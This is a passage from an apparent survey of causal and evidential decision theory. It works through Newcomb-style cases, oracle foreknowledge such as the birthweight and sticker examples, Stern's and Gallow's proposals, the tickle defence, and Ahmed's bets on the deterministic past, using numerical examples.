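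Spohn applies the same approach to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. You receive the money for the intention alone, so by the afternoon you have no further reason to drink. You may be unable to form the intention because you foresee this. On Spohn's view, drinking the toxin can be rational under causal decision theory once the model includes how intentions and other attitudes cause actions.

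The obvious objection is that the forecast came before the agent faced the boxes. If her decision situation began only after the forecast, it cannot have influenced the forecast. If it began earlier, it could have influenced the forecast, but by now she may have no more control over it than over the contents of the box. Stern makes the related point that, with a perfect predictor, someone who wanted to bring about a forecast of one-boxing would have to set herself to take one box before the predictor made the forecast. That is a good causal reason to become a one-boxer in advance, and even a committed two-boxer can accept it. To reach Spohn's conclusion, one must also explain why the benefit of having had the right decision situation gives the agent a reason to take one box now.

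*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model. For example, an agent could know that her choice and the forecast match without knowing of any causal process that connects them. This approach avoids treating her past decision situation as something she can still set. But if neither her choice nor anything else she now controls influences the forecast, a causal decision theorist who bases her choice on its link to the forecast is again relying on a merely evidential correlation.

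## What happens when the agent already knows part of the outcome?

An agent's choice can be correlated with something it does not affect, even if the choice is a perfect intervention and she knows all the chances. This can happen when she has evidence, before she chooses, about something her choice may cause. Such evidence is called *exotic*, and in most examples it comes from an oracle, a crystal ball or a time traveller. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* quotes Lewis's remark that such decisions are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

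### The birthweight problem

In Stern's Birthweight Problem, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. She knows that underweight babies have better prospects if their mothers smoked during pregnancy, because the most likely explanation other than smoking is a dangerous genetic condition. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Should she start smoking?

Among low-birthweight babies, those born to smokers die less often than those born to non-smokers, although smoking does not protect them. Pearl explains this "birthweight paradox" by noting that birthweight is a collider. Smoking and other, more dangerous conditions both reduce it, so a small baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to have one of those conditions.

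The causal graph, with I for the intervention on smoking, is:

I → smoking → birthweight ← genetic condition

The only path from I to the condition runs through this collider, so the oracle's news opens it.

A simplified version shows how strong the correlation can be. Suppose the condition has a probability of 0.1, and the baby will be underweight exactly when the mother smokes or the condition is present. Suppose also that, before hearing from the oracle, the woman thinks she is as likely to smoke as not.

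| Her choice | Condition | Birthweight | Credence before the news | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Present | Low | 0.05 | 1/11 |
| Smoke | Absent | Low | 0.45 | 9/11 |
| Abstain | Present | Low | 0.05 | 1/11 |
| Abstain | Absent | Normal | 0.45 | 0 |

The news rules out the last row. In the rows where she smokes, the condition still has a probability of 0.1, because smoking guarantees a low birthweight and so the news adds no information. In the only remaining row where she abstains, the condition is present. The probability of the condition therefore depends on her choice, rising from 0.1 if she smokes to 1 if she abstains, although nothing she does now can affect her baby's genes.

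Suppose she values a baby without the condition at 100, a baby with it at 0, and smoking itself at −5, and does not care about birthweight in itself. If she conditions on the news and on her intervention, smoking is worth 90 − 5 = 85 and abstaining is worth 0, so by Glymour and Meek's rule she should smoke. The same would hold even if she valued smoking itself at −89.

### Why averaging over hypotheses does not settle it

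Stern's 2017 theory, which averages over causal hypotheses, does not help here. The woman knows both the graph and the chances, so she has only one hypothesis to average over. If she uses the oracle's news when she evaluates her options under that hypothesis, she gets 85 and 0 again. Stern accepts that the theory guarantees causal advice only when choice is not exotic.

She could divide the possibilities further by whether the condition is present. If it is present, smoking is worth −5 and abstaining 0. If it is absent, smoking is worth 95, but the value of abstaining is unclear, because with no condition and no smoking the baby would have a normal weight, which contradicts what she knows. So the probability she needs would be conditional on something impossible.

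A fallible oracle removes the contradiction, but the correlation remains. Suppose the oracle reports the birthweight correctly 99% of the time. If the woman abstains, either the condition is present and the oracle is right (0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099), or it is absent and the oracle is wrong (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009). The probability of the condition is therefore 0.099/0.108, or about 92%, compared with 10% if she smokes.

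In Gallow's formulation of orthodox causal decision theory, an option can make the news false. The woman first updates on everything she knows, which raises her credence in the condition to 2/11. She then asks what each option would bring about, holding the baby's genes fixed. If the condition is absent, abstaining would produce a baby of normal weight, despite what the oracle said. Smoking is therefore worth about 82 − 5 = 77 and abstaining about 82, so she should abstain. The calculation reaches this causal verdict by giving a probability of 9/11 to an outcome of abstaining that she has already ruled out.

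### Treating the evidence as an intervention

Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (2021) proposes a way to hold the oracle's news fixed without creating a correlation. The agent still treats her options as interventions, but she conditions on an intervention that produces the exotic evidence rather than on the evidence itself.

In the birthweight case, she supposes that something outside the model makes the baby underweight. This removes the arrows into birthweight from both smoking and the condition. Since neither of them now explains the low weight, the condition has a probability of 0.1 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth 90 − 5 = 85 and abstaining is worth 90, so she should abstain.

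The method also works for other colliders. An intervention on an effect of her choice is not itself an effect of her choice, so conditioning on the intervention cannot open a path between the choice and another variable.

Stern's example of the fallen door, which he owes to Nevin Climenhaga, has the same structure. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door if necessary. Your crystal ball shows your own front door lying on the ground tomorrow morning. Suppose that only you or the burglar could have knocked it down. If you kick it down yourself, the probability of a burglary is 1/1000, but if you don't, a burglary is certain. If you condition on what you saw, you will kick the door down and hurt your foot to get good news about the burglar. Under Stern's rule, you suppose that something else knocks the door down. The probability of a burglary is then 1/1000 whether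 or not you kick the door, so you leave it alone. Stern insists that this is the causal choice, but not that it is the right one.

The rule requires her to ignore some of her evidence. Her credence in the condition rose from 10% to 18% because a low birthweight is some evidence of it, yet the rule has her use 10% when she decides about smoking. If she also had to decide whether to pay for a treatment that had no effect on birthweight, the oracle's news would be ordinary evidence for that decision, and she should use 18%. She would then use 10% for one decision and 18% for the other, though both concern the same condition and are made on the same afternoon.

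Stern claims that while she deliberates, she should disregard the possibility that her own smoking will make the baby underweight, because a genuine choice must be independent of anything she treats as settled. He accepts that she has good reason to think her smoking might have this effect, and he does not claim that she should believe an outside cause will. He finds a precedent in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that an agent's present volition is, for her, irrelevant to any past event, though it may be a sign of the past to someone else. Stern later also defended this independence condition by appeal to the chances of genuine choices.

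Stern acknowledges that giving up ordinary updating might be the start of an argument against causal decision theory. Bayesians normally require an agent to condition on exactly what she has learned, and there are many arguments for doing so. Stern also mentions in a note that an intervention on the evidence cuts its links to background conditions. If those conditions determine what her choice would cause, the rule can lead her to ignore information that matters even for a purely causal decision.

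The rule is also incomplete when the news is vague. Suppose an oracle tells a smoker that her lungs will blacken, but not whether moderately or severely. No single value of the variable represents this news, so an intervention cannot set the variable to match it. Stern suggests conditioning instead on an outside cause that rules out healthy lungs but leaves the severity open. Many such causes are possible, and they can imply different probabilities for moderate and severe damage, so the agent needs a further principle to choose between them.

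Stern argues that the rule has ordinary uses, even though few people consult oracles. Some people wrongly believe that they have seen the future, and a theory of rational choice should be able to advise them, as it advises people with other mistaken beliefs. More importantly, a simplified model can force someone to treat ordinary evidence as evidence about the future. A woman may learn from a medical test that her lungs are already black, when her only model, taken from a journal article, has a variable for the future state of her lungs but none for their present state. Since black lungs stay black, she has to enter the test result as a fact about the future. Her lungs will be black for a reason that does not depend on her choice, so updating on an intervention is correct for forming beliefs as well as for making decisions. This is the rule's most secure application, because she does not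 have to ignore anything she knows.

### Crystal balls and time machines

Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, had already extended Glymour and Meek's approach to exotic decisions. He proposed that an agent first suppose that she intervenes and then update on her evidence.

The order matters in another of Stern's examples. Smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle reveals that a future medical test will find the agent's lungs black. Suppose, to add some numbers, that lungs blacken with probability 0.9 in smokers and 0.1 in abstainers, and that cancer follows in 50% of people with black lungs and 10% of others. A version of causal decision theory that uses only these chances ignores what the oracle revealed, and puts her risk of cancer at 46% if she smokes and 14% if she abstains. If she supposes an intervention and then updates on the test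 result, the risk is 50% either way. Hitchcock's method therefore allows her to smoke if she enjoys it, which Stern considers the intuitive answer.

Hitchcock's method also handles a time-travel case that Andy Egan introduced as a counterexample to causal decision theory. An agent with a time machine can send fire trucks to save the Library of Alexandria, or go back herself and steal one volume before the fire. She knows that the library burned, but cannot rule out that one volume will reach her. Egan thinks she should steal the volume. Stern reports that Hitchcock uses an outcome variable with three values: no volumes saved, one saved, or all saved.

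Suppose she is equally likely to choose either plan, and each plan has an independent 1/2 chance of facing an obstacle that would stop it. This gives eight equally likely cases, depending on which plan she chooses, whether an obstacle would stop the trucks, and whether one would stop the theft. History rules out the two cases in which she sends the trucks and nothing stops them. An obstacle would stop the trucks in four of the remaining six. If she updates first and then considers each intervention, the trucks have a 1/3 chance of saving everything and the theft has a 1/2 chance of saving one volume. She would therefore send the trucks if she valued the whole library at more than 1.5 times one volume. If she considers each intervention first and then updates, the trucks are certain to fail and the theft still has a 1/2 chance, so she steals the volume.

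One might doubt that she has the evidence the story gives her. Michael Dummett argued that backwards causation is possible only if the agent cannot get reliable, independent information about the past effects of her actions. Clark Glymour similarly worried that, in the Alexandria case, history may show only that if she succeeds, she will also hide the books or bring them to the present, so that everyone presumes the fire destroyed them.

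Updating after the intervention works in the medical case because the state of the lungs blocks the only path from smoking to cancer. It fails when the evidence concerns a collider. In the birthweight example, the different orders of calculation give these results.

| Method | Chance of the condition if she smokes | If she abstains | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update on the news, then intervene on the choice (orthodox CDT) | 18% | 18% | Abstain |
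| Intervene on the choice, then update on the news (Hitchcock) | 10% | 100% | Smoke |
| Intervene on both the choice and the birthweight (Stern) | 10% | 10% | Abstain |

Gallow gives a purer example of the same problem, adapted from John Roberts. Santa has put a toy in either your gift or your sister's, and coal in the other. You may put a decorative sticker on either gift, and an oracle says that the gift you choose will contain the toy. The sticker doesn't affect who gets the toy. But because you know that the gift with the sticker will contain the toy, your choice is evidence about what Santa did, just as one coin becomes evidence about the other when you know that the bell rang. If getting the toy is worth 1 and getting the coal 0, Hitchcock's method assigns 1 to putting the sticker on your own gift and 0 to putting it on your sister's. If the toy were worth $100 to you, the method would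 recommend paying $90 to put the sticker on your own gift.

Gallow compares this to choosing between two boxes that always hold the same amount. A reliable predictor put $100 in each if it expected you to take one box, and $10 in each if it expected you to take the other. Taking the first box is better news, but your choice makes no difference to what you get. Gallow recommends asking how the choice looks to a friend who can see inside the boxes or the gifts. Whatever the friend sees, paying for the sticker looks like a waste of money. A causal theorist who accepts this reasoning when the correlation comes from a prediction has little reason to reject it when the correlation comes from an oracle.

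He concludes that Glymour and Meek misdescribed the dispute between causal and evidential theorists. If the dispute were only about whether choices are interventions, it would end once both sides agreed that they are. But it continues in the sticker case, because even a perfectly free placement of the sticker is good or bad news about Santa.

### Lewis and Rabinowicz on chance

Part of the difficulty is working out what an option would bring about. In another of Gallow's examples, you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads. An oracle tells you it will land tails. If the probability that you would win were the coin's 50% chance of landing heads, betting would be worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and you should accept a bet you know you will lose.

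Gallow reports that Howard Sobel and Wlodek Rabinowicz saw that this way of using chances violates *Strong Centering*, the principle that if you do choose an option, then what would happen if you chose it is what actually happens. For example, if you bet on heads and the coin lands tails, the principle implies that you would lose if you bet, not that you would have an even chance of losing. Lewis's theory of counterfactuals implies a version of the principle, but he rejected it in his causal decision theory. He noted that he could not have formulated that theory with dependency hypotheses if he had accepted the principle. Gallow finds no independent reason to reject it and sides with Rabinowicz.

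Strong Centering is not enough. If your credence that you will bet is c, Strong Centering values betting at 25 − 75c dollars, so betting still looks good whenever c is below 1/3. Gallow adds a principle he calls *Causal Independence*, which says that whatever your choice does not affect would stay the same if you chose differently. The coin would therefore still land tails if you bet, so betting is worth −$50. He thinks the problem revealed by the oracle case lies in the account of counterfactuals, not in causal decision theory.

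A case from Lewis's 1982 letter to Rabinowicz is harder, because the agent's choice does affect the outcome that the oracle foretells. In Gallow's version, a pauper must go into battle tomorrow. He has a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it, but the armour would cost his life's savings. An oracle says that he will survive. He values surviving at 10 and keeping his savings at 1.

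- If he uses the chances alone, buying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and not buying is worth 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2, so he should buy.
- If he takes his survival as settled whatever he does, buying is worth 10 and not buying is worth 11, so he should keep his money.
- Under Strong Centering, if his credence that he will buy is c, buying is worth 9 + c and not buying is worth 11 − 9c. He should buy if c is above 1/5 and keep his money if it is below.

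Lewis's own answer is not obvious. His formula uses the pauper's credence that he will survive, given an option and a dependency hypothesis. Gallow uses the Principal Principle to replace that credence with the chance of survival, and the formula then favours buying. Stern reads the formula as holding the foretold outcome fixed in cases of this kind, so that it favours keeping the money. Under the Principal Principle, credence normally matches chance, but Lewis made an exception for *inadmissible* evidence, such as an oracle's report of how a coin will land. The pauper has evidence of this kind. Lewis thought intuitions about these cases were too unclear to decide between theories, but Rabinowicz took them as a reason to prefer some versions of causal decision theory to others.

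Gallow accepts that the theory's advice depends on what the pauper expects to do and that this is a problem, but he denies that the problem is new. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's *Death in Damascus*, Death has predicted which city you will go to, Aleppo or Damascus, and is waiting there. The more confident you are of going to one city, the better the other looks. This case involves no oracle, so the theory needs some answer to such cases whether or not foreknowledge is possible.

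### When her own choice explains the evidence

Gallow also objects to Stern's repair. Suppose that the woman in the medical example is very confident that only smoking blackens lungs, and the oracle still tells her that hers will blacken. Under Stern's rule, she supposes that some outside cause blackens them, concludes that smoking can do no further harm, and smokes. But she doesn't know that her lungs will blacken whatever she does, and if she smokes, her smoking will almost certainly be what blackens them and may well kill her.

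In a second example, without the medical details, an agent can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle says that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If an outside cause makes her $100 richer, she will be $100 richer whichever she takes. Stern's rule then assigns both options the same value and permits her to take the $1.

Gallow argues that deliberation can undermine knowledge, and that an agent should not rely on such knowledge when she chooses. Someone who knows he will oversleep may also know he will miss a meeting. He cannot use the fact that he will miss it as a reason to stay in bed, because he would not know this if he got up. Similarly, if the woman finds herself deciding not to smoke, she should begin to suspect that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered what it said.

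Stern replies that Gallow has applied the rule to a case it doesn't cover. If an agent is certain that her evidence obtains because of the choice she is making, she can rule out an outside cause for it. She should therefore be certain that she is not making a genuine choice, and the standards of practical rationality do not apply to her. On this view, the rule implies that what she does doesn't matter, rather than telling her to smoke or permitting her to take the $1.

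That is hard to accept when the agent can see a $100 note in front of her. The reply also covers only agents who are certain, and Gallow's smoker is only very confident. Suppose she has a credence of 0.99 that only smoking could blacken her lungs and 0.01 that something else will. She can't rule out an outside cause, so by Stern's standard she may still be making a genuine choice. He holds that an agent should then consider only the possibilities in which her choice is genuine, however unlikely they are. She would therefore smoke on the basis of a 1% possibility, and the reply gives her no reason not to.

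## Can the problem be removed by limiting what counts as a genuine choice?

Stern replied to Gallow that someone whose own act explains her evidence is not making a genuine choice. Several philosophers have proposed similar conditions on what an agent must know or believe about her choice while making it. If every genuine choice met the right conditions, no genuine choice would be evidence for anything the agent cannot affect, and she could use the evidential formula without acting on a spurious correlation. But conditions strong enough to guarantee this would exclude many ordinary decisions.

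### The tickle defence

Eells and Price made the earliest attempt, arguing that an agent who takes account of her own inclinations learns nothing further from her choice. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the urge, or "tickle", she feels before she acts.

Suppose that the gene makes people smoke only by giving them an urge to smoke. The urge occurs in 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers, and 87.5% of people with the urge smoke, compared with 12.5% of people without it. As before, 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers then smoke. An agent who notices the urge should be 90% confident that she carries the gene. Whether she smokes is no further evidence about the gene, because among people with the urge, smokers and abstainers carry it equally often. Her probability of cancer is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46% either way, so the evidential formula gives −36 for smoking and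 −46 for abstaining. If she notices that she has no urge, the values are −4 and −14, so she should smoke whether or not she has the urge.

In Newcomb's problem, whether the defence works depends on what the predictor tracks. Suppose the agent feels inclined to take one box. If the opaque box holds the million for 90% of people with that inclination, whatever they go on to do, the evidential formula gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $901,000 for two-boxing. Now suppose the forecast is right 90% of the time both for people who follow their inclination and for people who change their minds. Among those inclined to take one box, the million is then there for 90% of the people who do so and 10% of the people who take both. Knowing her inclination does not remove this correlation, and the formula gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Stern says philosophers now widely accept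 that in some cases the agent's evidence does not screen off the correlation.

Eells's own version relied on the agent's knowledge of her beliefs and desires instead of a felt urge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know what she believes and wants but not how these produce her choice. If she doubts that she maximizes expected utility, she can still learn something new from her choice. Eells answered with a version in which she deliberates in stages. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes her calculating the value of each option, inclining tentatively towards one, recalculating in light of that inclination, and so on. Howard Sobel argued that even this does not always give the same advice as causal decision theory. Simon Huttegger, who developed the approach further in 2023, accepts that the two theories may still disagree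 if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does.

Another difficulty is that people do not always do what they decide to do. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) discusses an example from Bas van Fraassen based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard dilemma, two isolated suspects each decide whether to inform on the other. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither informs than if both do. In van Fraassen's version, either suspect may accidentally do the opposite of what he decided, and their slips are highly correlated.

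Suppose each suspect knows that both have decided to inform. Each has a 10% chance of accidentally staying silent, and when one slips, the other does too 80% of the time. They each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both inform. If only one informs, he goes free and the other serves ten years. A suspect who stays silent should expect to serve 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 years, and one who informs about 4.9. So the evidential formula, applied to the acts themselves, favours silence. This remains true even if a suspect knows his own beliefs and desires, because the slips do not come from them alone.

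### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Levi held that deliberation and prediction crowd each other out. He wanted an agent to have fewer opinions about herself, whereas the tickle defence requires her to know more. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, from a strong one, that she should not assign any of them a probability.

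He argues for the strong thesis by considering bets. Suppose an agent values option a at 10 and option b at 4, and someone offers her a bet that pays 100 if she chooses a and nothing if she chooses b. Even if the bet costs 99, she does best by buying it and choosing a, for a total of 10 + 100 − 99 = 11. The same is true at any price below 100, so her fair betting rate on a is 1. If betting rates measure credences, she is certain that she will choose a. By the weak thesis, b is then not one of her options. This reasoning would eliminate every option that was worse than another, leaving nothing for principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she can assign these probabilities.

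Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to accept the bet together with the act *a* but not on its own. Levi replies that if she controls whether she does *a*, she never faces the bet on its own. But his argument also assumes, as he acknowledges, that credences and betting rates coincide. Joyce thinks the example shows only that credences about one's own acts are hard to measure. Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, also rejects Levi's thesis.

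Even if Levi is right, the spurious correlations can remain. Ramsey held that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. An agent can be 90% confident that the million is there, supposing that she takes one box, without having any view about how likely she is to take one box. She can then still use the evidential formula, although the usual definition of P(S | A), which divides by P(A), would require her to have a credence that she will take one box.

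### Evidential autonomy

Joyce lets an agent assign probabilities to her own acts. But according to his *evidential autonomy thesis*, an agent who regards herself as free need not base those probabilities on the evidence she had before deliberating. Someone who has drunk tea every morning for a year can decide to have coffee, and her decision is then better evidence of what she will drink this morning than her habit is. Joyce also holds that a belief about one's own decision can be self-fulfilling. As an option comes to look better, the agent becomes more confident that she will choose it, and her growing confidence is itself evidence that she will.

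Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce and Levi differ mainly in terminology. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief, whereas Levi, like Ramsey, uses words such as "belief" and "prediction" only for states that respond to evidence in the ordinary way. Ramsey wrote in 1929 that an agent's present act is not "an intellectual problem" for her, because she can make it true or false that she will act. He and Joyce both restrict the point to current deliberation, so someone who has given up smoking can still sensibly wonder whether she will keep it up.

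Liu and Price explain evidential autonomy using the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she thinks about the weather, not about her state of mind. Similarly, if you ask her what she is about to do, she considers what she has reason to do, and learns the answer by deciding. Liu and Price think Joyce's thesis is too weak, because it suggests that an agent may choose whether to ignore the evidence about her act. On their view, an agent who is deliberating is no longer trying to settle the question by evidence.

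Joyce's thesis does not by itself remove the correlation in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent raises her credence that she will take one box from 50% to 90%, without regard to her past behaviour. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, her credence that the box contains the million should rise from 50% to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. She has formed her opinion about her act freely, but the act is still evidence about the box. Joyce accepts that acts and states can be strongly correlated in Newcomb problems, and he still regards these problems as genuine decisions. His causal theory does not use the correlation to evaluate the options.

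In 1993, Price made the stronger claim that agents treat free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. Stern uses "evidential autonomy" for the similarly strong condition that a genuine choice is independent, in the agent's credences, of anything she takes to be settled.

The stronger condition does not follow from Joyce's, even though independence is symmetrical. By symmetry, if learning that the box is full should not affect the agent's credence that she will take one box, then taking one box should not affect her credence that the box is full. But Joyce's thesis only permits her to disregard evidence about her act while she is making up her mind, which gives her no reason to think the predictor is less reliable about her than about others.

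### Chance transparency

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to secure the independence he needs by restricting the chances of genuine choices. He keeps Glymour and Meek's requirement that a genuine choice is an intervention and adds a condition called *chance transparency*. For each option, the agent must be certain what the chance is that she will choose it. This chance can differ between options, but it must be the same under all of her causal hypotheses.

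This is enough to remove the correlation that uncertainty about chances created. Let wᵢ be her credence in hypothesis Kᵢ, let c be the chance of option A on every hypothesis, and let qᵢ be the chance on Kᵢ of an outcome O that A does not affect. Since A is an intervention, the Causal Markov Condition makes A and O independent on each hypothesis, so the chance of both is cqᵢ. Averaging over the hypotheses gives:

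Cr(A) = Σ wᵢc = c

Cr(O) = Σ wᵢqᵢ

Cr(A & O) = Σ wᵢcqᵢ = c × Σ wᵢqᵢ = Cr(A) × Cr(O)

A is equally likely under every hypothesis, so choosing A is no evidence for one hypothesis over another, and the covariance is zero. With only two hypotheses, the factor p₁ − p₂ in the earlier covariance formula is zero.

Suppose that, in the example of the useless substance, both High and Low give the agent a 0.7 chance of taking it. If she takes it, her credence in each hypothesis stays at 0.5, and so does her credence that she will stay healthy. Conditioning on her intervention then gives a value of 40 for taking the substance and 50 for declining it, so she declines. The method also works if she has another hypothesis on which the substance protects her. Since her choice never changes the weights of the hypotheses, conditioning on it always gives the same values as Stern's 2017 theory, which uses her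 original weights.

Glymour and Meek suppose that no one is actually intervening and treat interventions as hypothetical, so every hypothesis gives each intervention a chance of zero. This may seem to satisfy chance transparency, but Stern objects that one cannot condition in the ordinary way on something that has no chance of happening. The agent would be asking what would be likely if she performed a hypothetical act, as causal decision theorists do, and would no longer be using the evidential formula. Stern makes the same objection to Pearl's do-operator.

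To support chance transparency, Stern appeals to the popular view that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. He suggests interpreting this knowledge as immediate access to the chances of their choices, but that goes further than the popular view. Someone can know that she is about to decline the substance because she has just decided to, and still not know how likely that decision was a moment earlier.

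Schwarz's original example shows a drawback of adding the condition. His agent thinks that the chance of her taking the substance is either 0.9 or 0.1, and has good evidence for both figures. She therefore violates chance transparency, and Stern's condition implies that she is not making a genuine choice, but not that she should decline the substance.

### Chance indifference

Chance transparency does not help an agent who has exotic evidence. In the birthweight problem, the pregnant woman knows all the chances, so she meets this requirement automatically. The oracle's news raises her chance of smoking from 1/2 to 10/11. She can be certain of the new figure too, but her choice is now correlated with the baby's genetic condition.

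Stern therefore considers a second condition, *chance indifference*, on which a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance, such as 1/2 each for two options. An agent could satisfy this condition without knowing it, but if she believes that she satisfies it, all of her hypotheses will agree on the chances of her options. This solves the problem of uncertain chances in the same way as chance transparency. Stern says that there would be no plausible rationale for fixing the chances differently, such as by making one option twice as likely as another.

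The oracle's news now makes the chances of the woman's two options unequal, so her choice may not be genuine. If she follows Stern's 2021 rule and supposes that some outside cause makes the baby underweight, each chance stays at 1/2. Stern had defended that rule by appealing to the stronger form of evidential autonomy. Chance indifference is meant to explain why genuine choices need such autonomy, because incoming evidence correlated with choices could make their chances unequal.

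The explanation depends on Stern's unusual notion of chance, which relativizes chances to the agent's evidence. If a reliable oracle predicts that a future coin toss will land heads, the chance of heads becomes 1. For Lewis, the oracle's report does not change the coin's chance of landing heads. On his view, the woman's chance of smoking could stay at 1/2 after the news, and chance indifference would give her no reason to disregard the news.

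Exotic evidence also does not always make your chances of choosing each option unequal. In Gallow's sticker case, suppose you and Santa were each equally likely to pick either gift. The oracle's news that your picks match leaves two equally likely cases, so your chance of choosing each gift is still 1/2. You satisfy chance indifference, but your choice is now perfectly correlated with Santa's. A version of the evidential formula that conditions on the news and your choice would still recommend paying for the sticker.

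Stern could reply that whether a choice is genuine should never depend on what evidence the agent receives, so an agent should treat symmetrical evidence like any other. That would restore the causal advice in the sticker case. But equal chances alone would not restore it, and the reply would rely on the stronger form of evidential autonomy that chance indifference was supposed to explain.

### Which decisions would still count?

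Chance indifference rules out many ordinary choices, although it may sound like common sense that nothing should push you towards an option if the choice is really yours. Stern acknowledges that people often come to a decision already disposed to choose in a certain way because of their upbringing, genes or personality. Under chance indifference, someone with a 95% chance of ordering tea would not be making a genuine choice between tea and coffee. The condition also rules out choices where someone has a strong preference. A person offered medicine or poison is almost certain to take the medicine, yet a theory of rational choice should at least be able to say that this is the right decision.

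The condition also depends on how one lists the options. If a woman is choosing whether to smoke, each option must have a chance of 1/2. If her options are two brands of cigarette and not smoking, each must have a chance of 1/3, so her chance of smoking is 2/3. The same chances cannot make both choices genuine, although the second is only a more detailed description of the first.

One could ask the agent only to pretend that her choice meets the conditions. Hitchcock similarly proposed in 1996 that an agent should pretend her act is free of causal influence. She could then deliberate without believing anything false about herself, but she would need a reason to follow advice that depends on the pretence.

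This difficulty is clear in Newcomb's problem, where an agent who doubts that her choice is an intervention should also doubt that it is genuine. Stern suggests that a two-boxer can accept this and set aside the possibilities in which her choice is not genuine, since the norms of rational choice do not apply in those cases.

In the population described earlier, only 20 people out of 100 are free and the predictor is right 90% of the time overall. An agent who knows only this should be 20% confident that she is choosing genuinely. If she considers only that possibility, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so she takes both boxes. If she considers every possibility, the evidential values are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. By her own credences, she would be giving up an expected $799,000 to gain an extra $1,000 in a case she is only 20% confident she is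 in.

Stern does not claim that either condition is true. He argues that chance transparency may be enough if decision theorists can set aside exotic evidence, and that chance indifference is attractive if they cannot. He does not object if someone finds these conditions, or the original requirement that choices be interventions, too demanding. He thinks this response could start a new argument against causal decision theory. If real choices do not meet the conditions, they can be correlated with things they do not affect, and an agent who maximizes expected value conditional on her choice should sometimes act on those correlations.

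That argument works only against people who want to derive causal advice from the evidential formula. Someone who relies on Lewis's formula, or on Stern's 2017 theory in ordinary cases, needs no restriction on the chances of her choice. However, she has to defend a causal rule of choice directly.

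## Are correlations that come from laws of nature or shared reasoning spurious?

Anyone who directly defends a causal rule of choice has to know which correlations the rule requires her to ignore. In most of the cases so far, a gene, a disposition or an oracle's report explained why an act was correlated with something it did not affect. Correlations are harder to classify when they follow from the laws of nature, seem to have no cause, or arise because two agents reason in the same way.

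### Betting on the past

The best-known case about laws comes from *Causal Decision Theory is false*, by Arif Ahmed, a critic of the theory. Billy offers Suzie two bets on P. P is the proposition that the state of the world in the distant past, together with the laws of nature, determined that she would now take Bet 2. Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is free to take either bet.

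| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

If her credence in P is p, Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 dollars. Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is. Nothing she does now can affect the distant past, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, the past determined that she would take it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she should take Bet 2 and that causal decision theory is false.

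The correlation between Suzie's bet and P is spurious in the sense defined at the outset, because her bet has no influence on P. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, a few people who take both boxes find the million. Here, nobody who takes Bet 1 wins $10, and nobody who takes Bet 2 loses $10. Suzie knows this, yet causal decision theory compares the bets using both outcomes.

Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, suspects that the wording of the case makes Bet 2 look better than it is. Ahmed first describes P loosely, as saying that the past was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. On that description, P implies that she takes Bet 2, so she could make P false by taking Bet 1. Causal decision theory would then recommend Bet 2, as Ahmed does. It would also recommend Bet 2 if Billy settled the bets by watching what she did, because her winnings would then depend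 on her act and not on the past.

The case is a problem for causal decision theory only if P is strictly about the past, for instance if it lists the ancient arrangements of particles that would lead Suzie to take Bet 2 under the laws of nature. P then amounts to a prediction that she will take Bet 2. It would be good news for her if P were true, but she has no control over whether it is. Schwarz has no strong intuition about this version, though he leans towards Bet 1.

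### What would the laws have been?

If the past and the laws determine what someone does, she could have acted differently only if the past had been different or something had broken the laws. McNamara notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that it is easy to turn this consequence into counterexamples to the counterfactual version of causal decision theory. Lewis's account of counterfactuals keeps the past the same and allows a small violation of law, which causes trouble when the agent is betting on the laws.

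Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) discusses such a case, also from Ahmed. A scientist is 99% confident in a system of deterministic laws, L. She must end a paper by endorsing L or denying it, and she cares only about being right. Suppose L is true and she is going to endorse it. If she had denied it, something would have broken the laws, so L would have been false and her denial correct. Now suppose L is true and she is going to deny it. If she had endorsed it, L would have been false, so she would have been wrong anyway. So whenever she would be right to endorse L, she would also be right to deny it. Causal decision theory therefore permits her to deny L. As Schwarz observed in an earlier post, *Decision-making under determinism*, she would then be signalling something she is confident is false.

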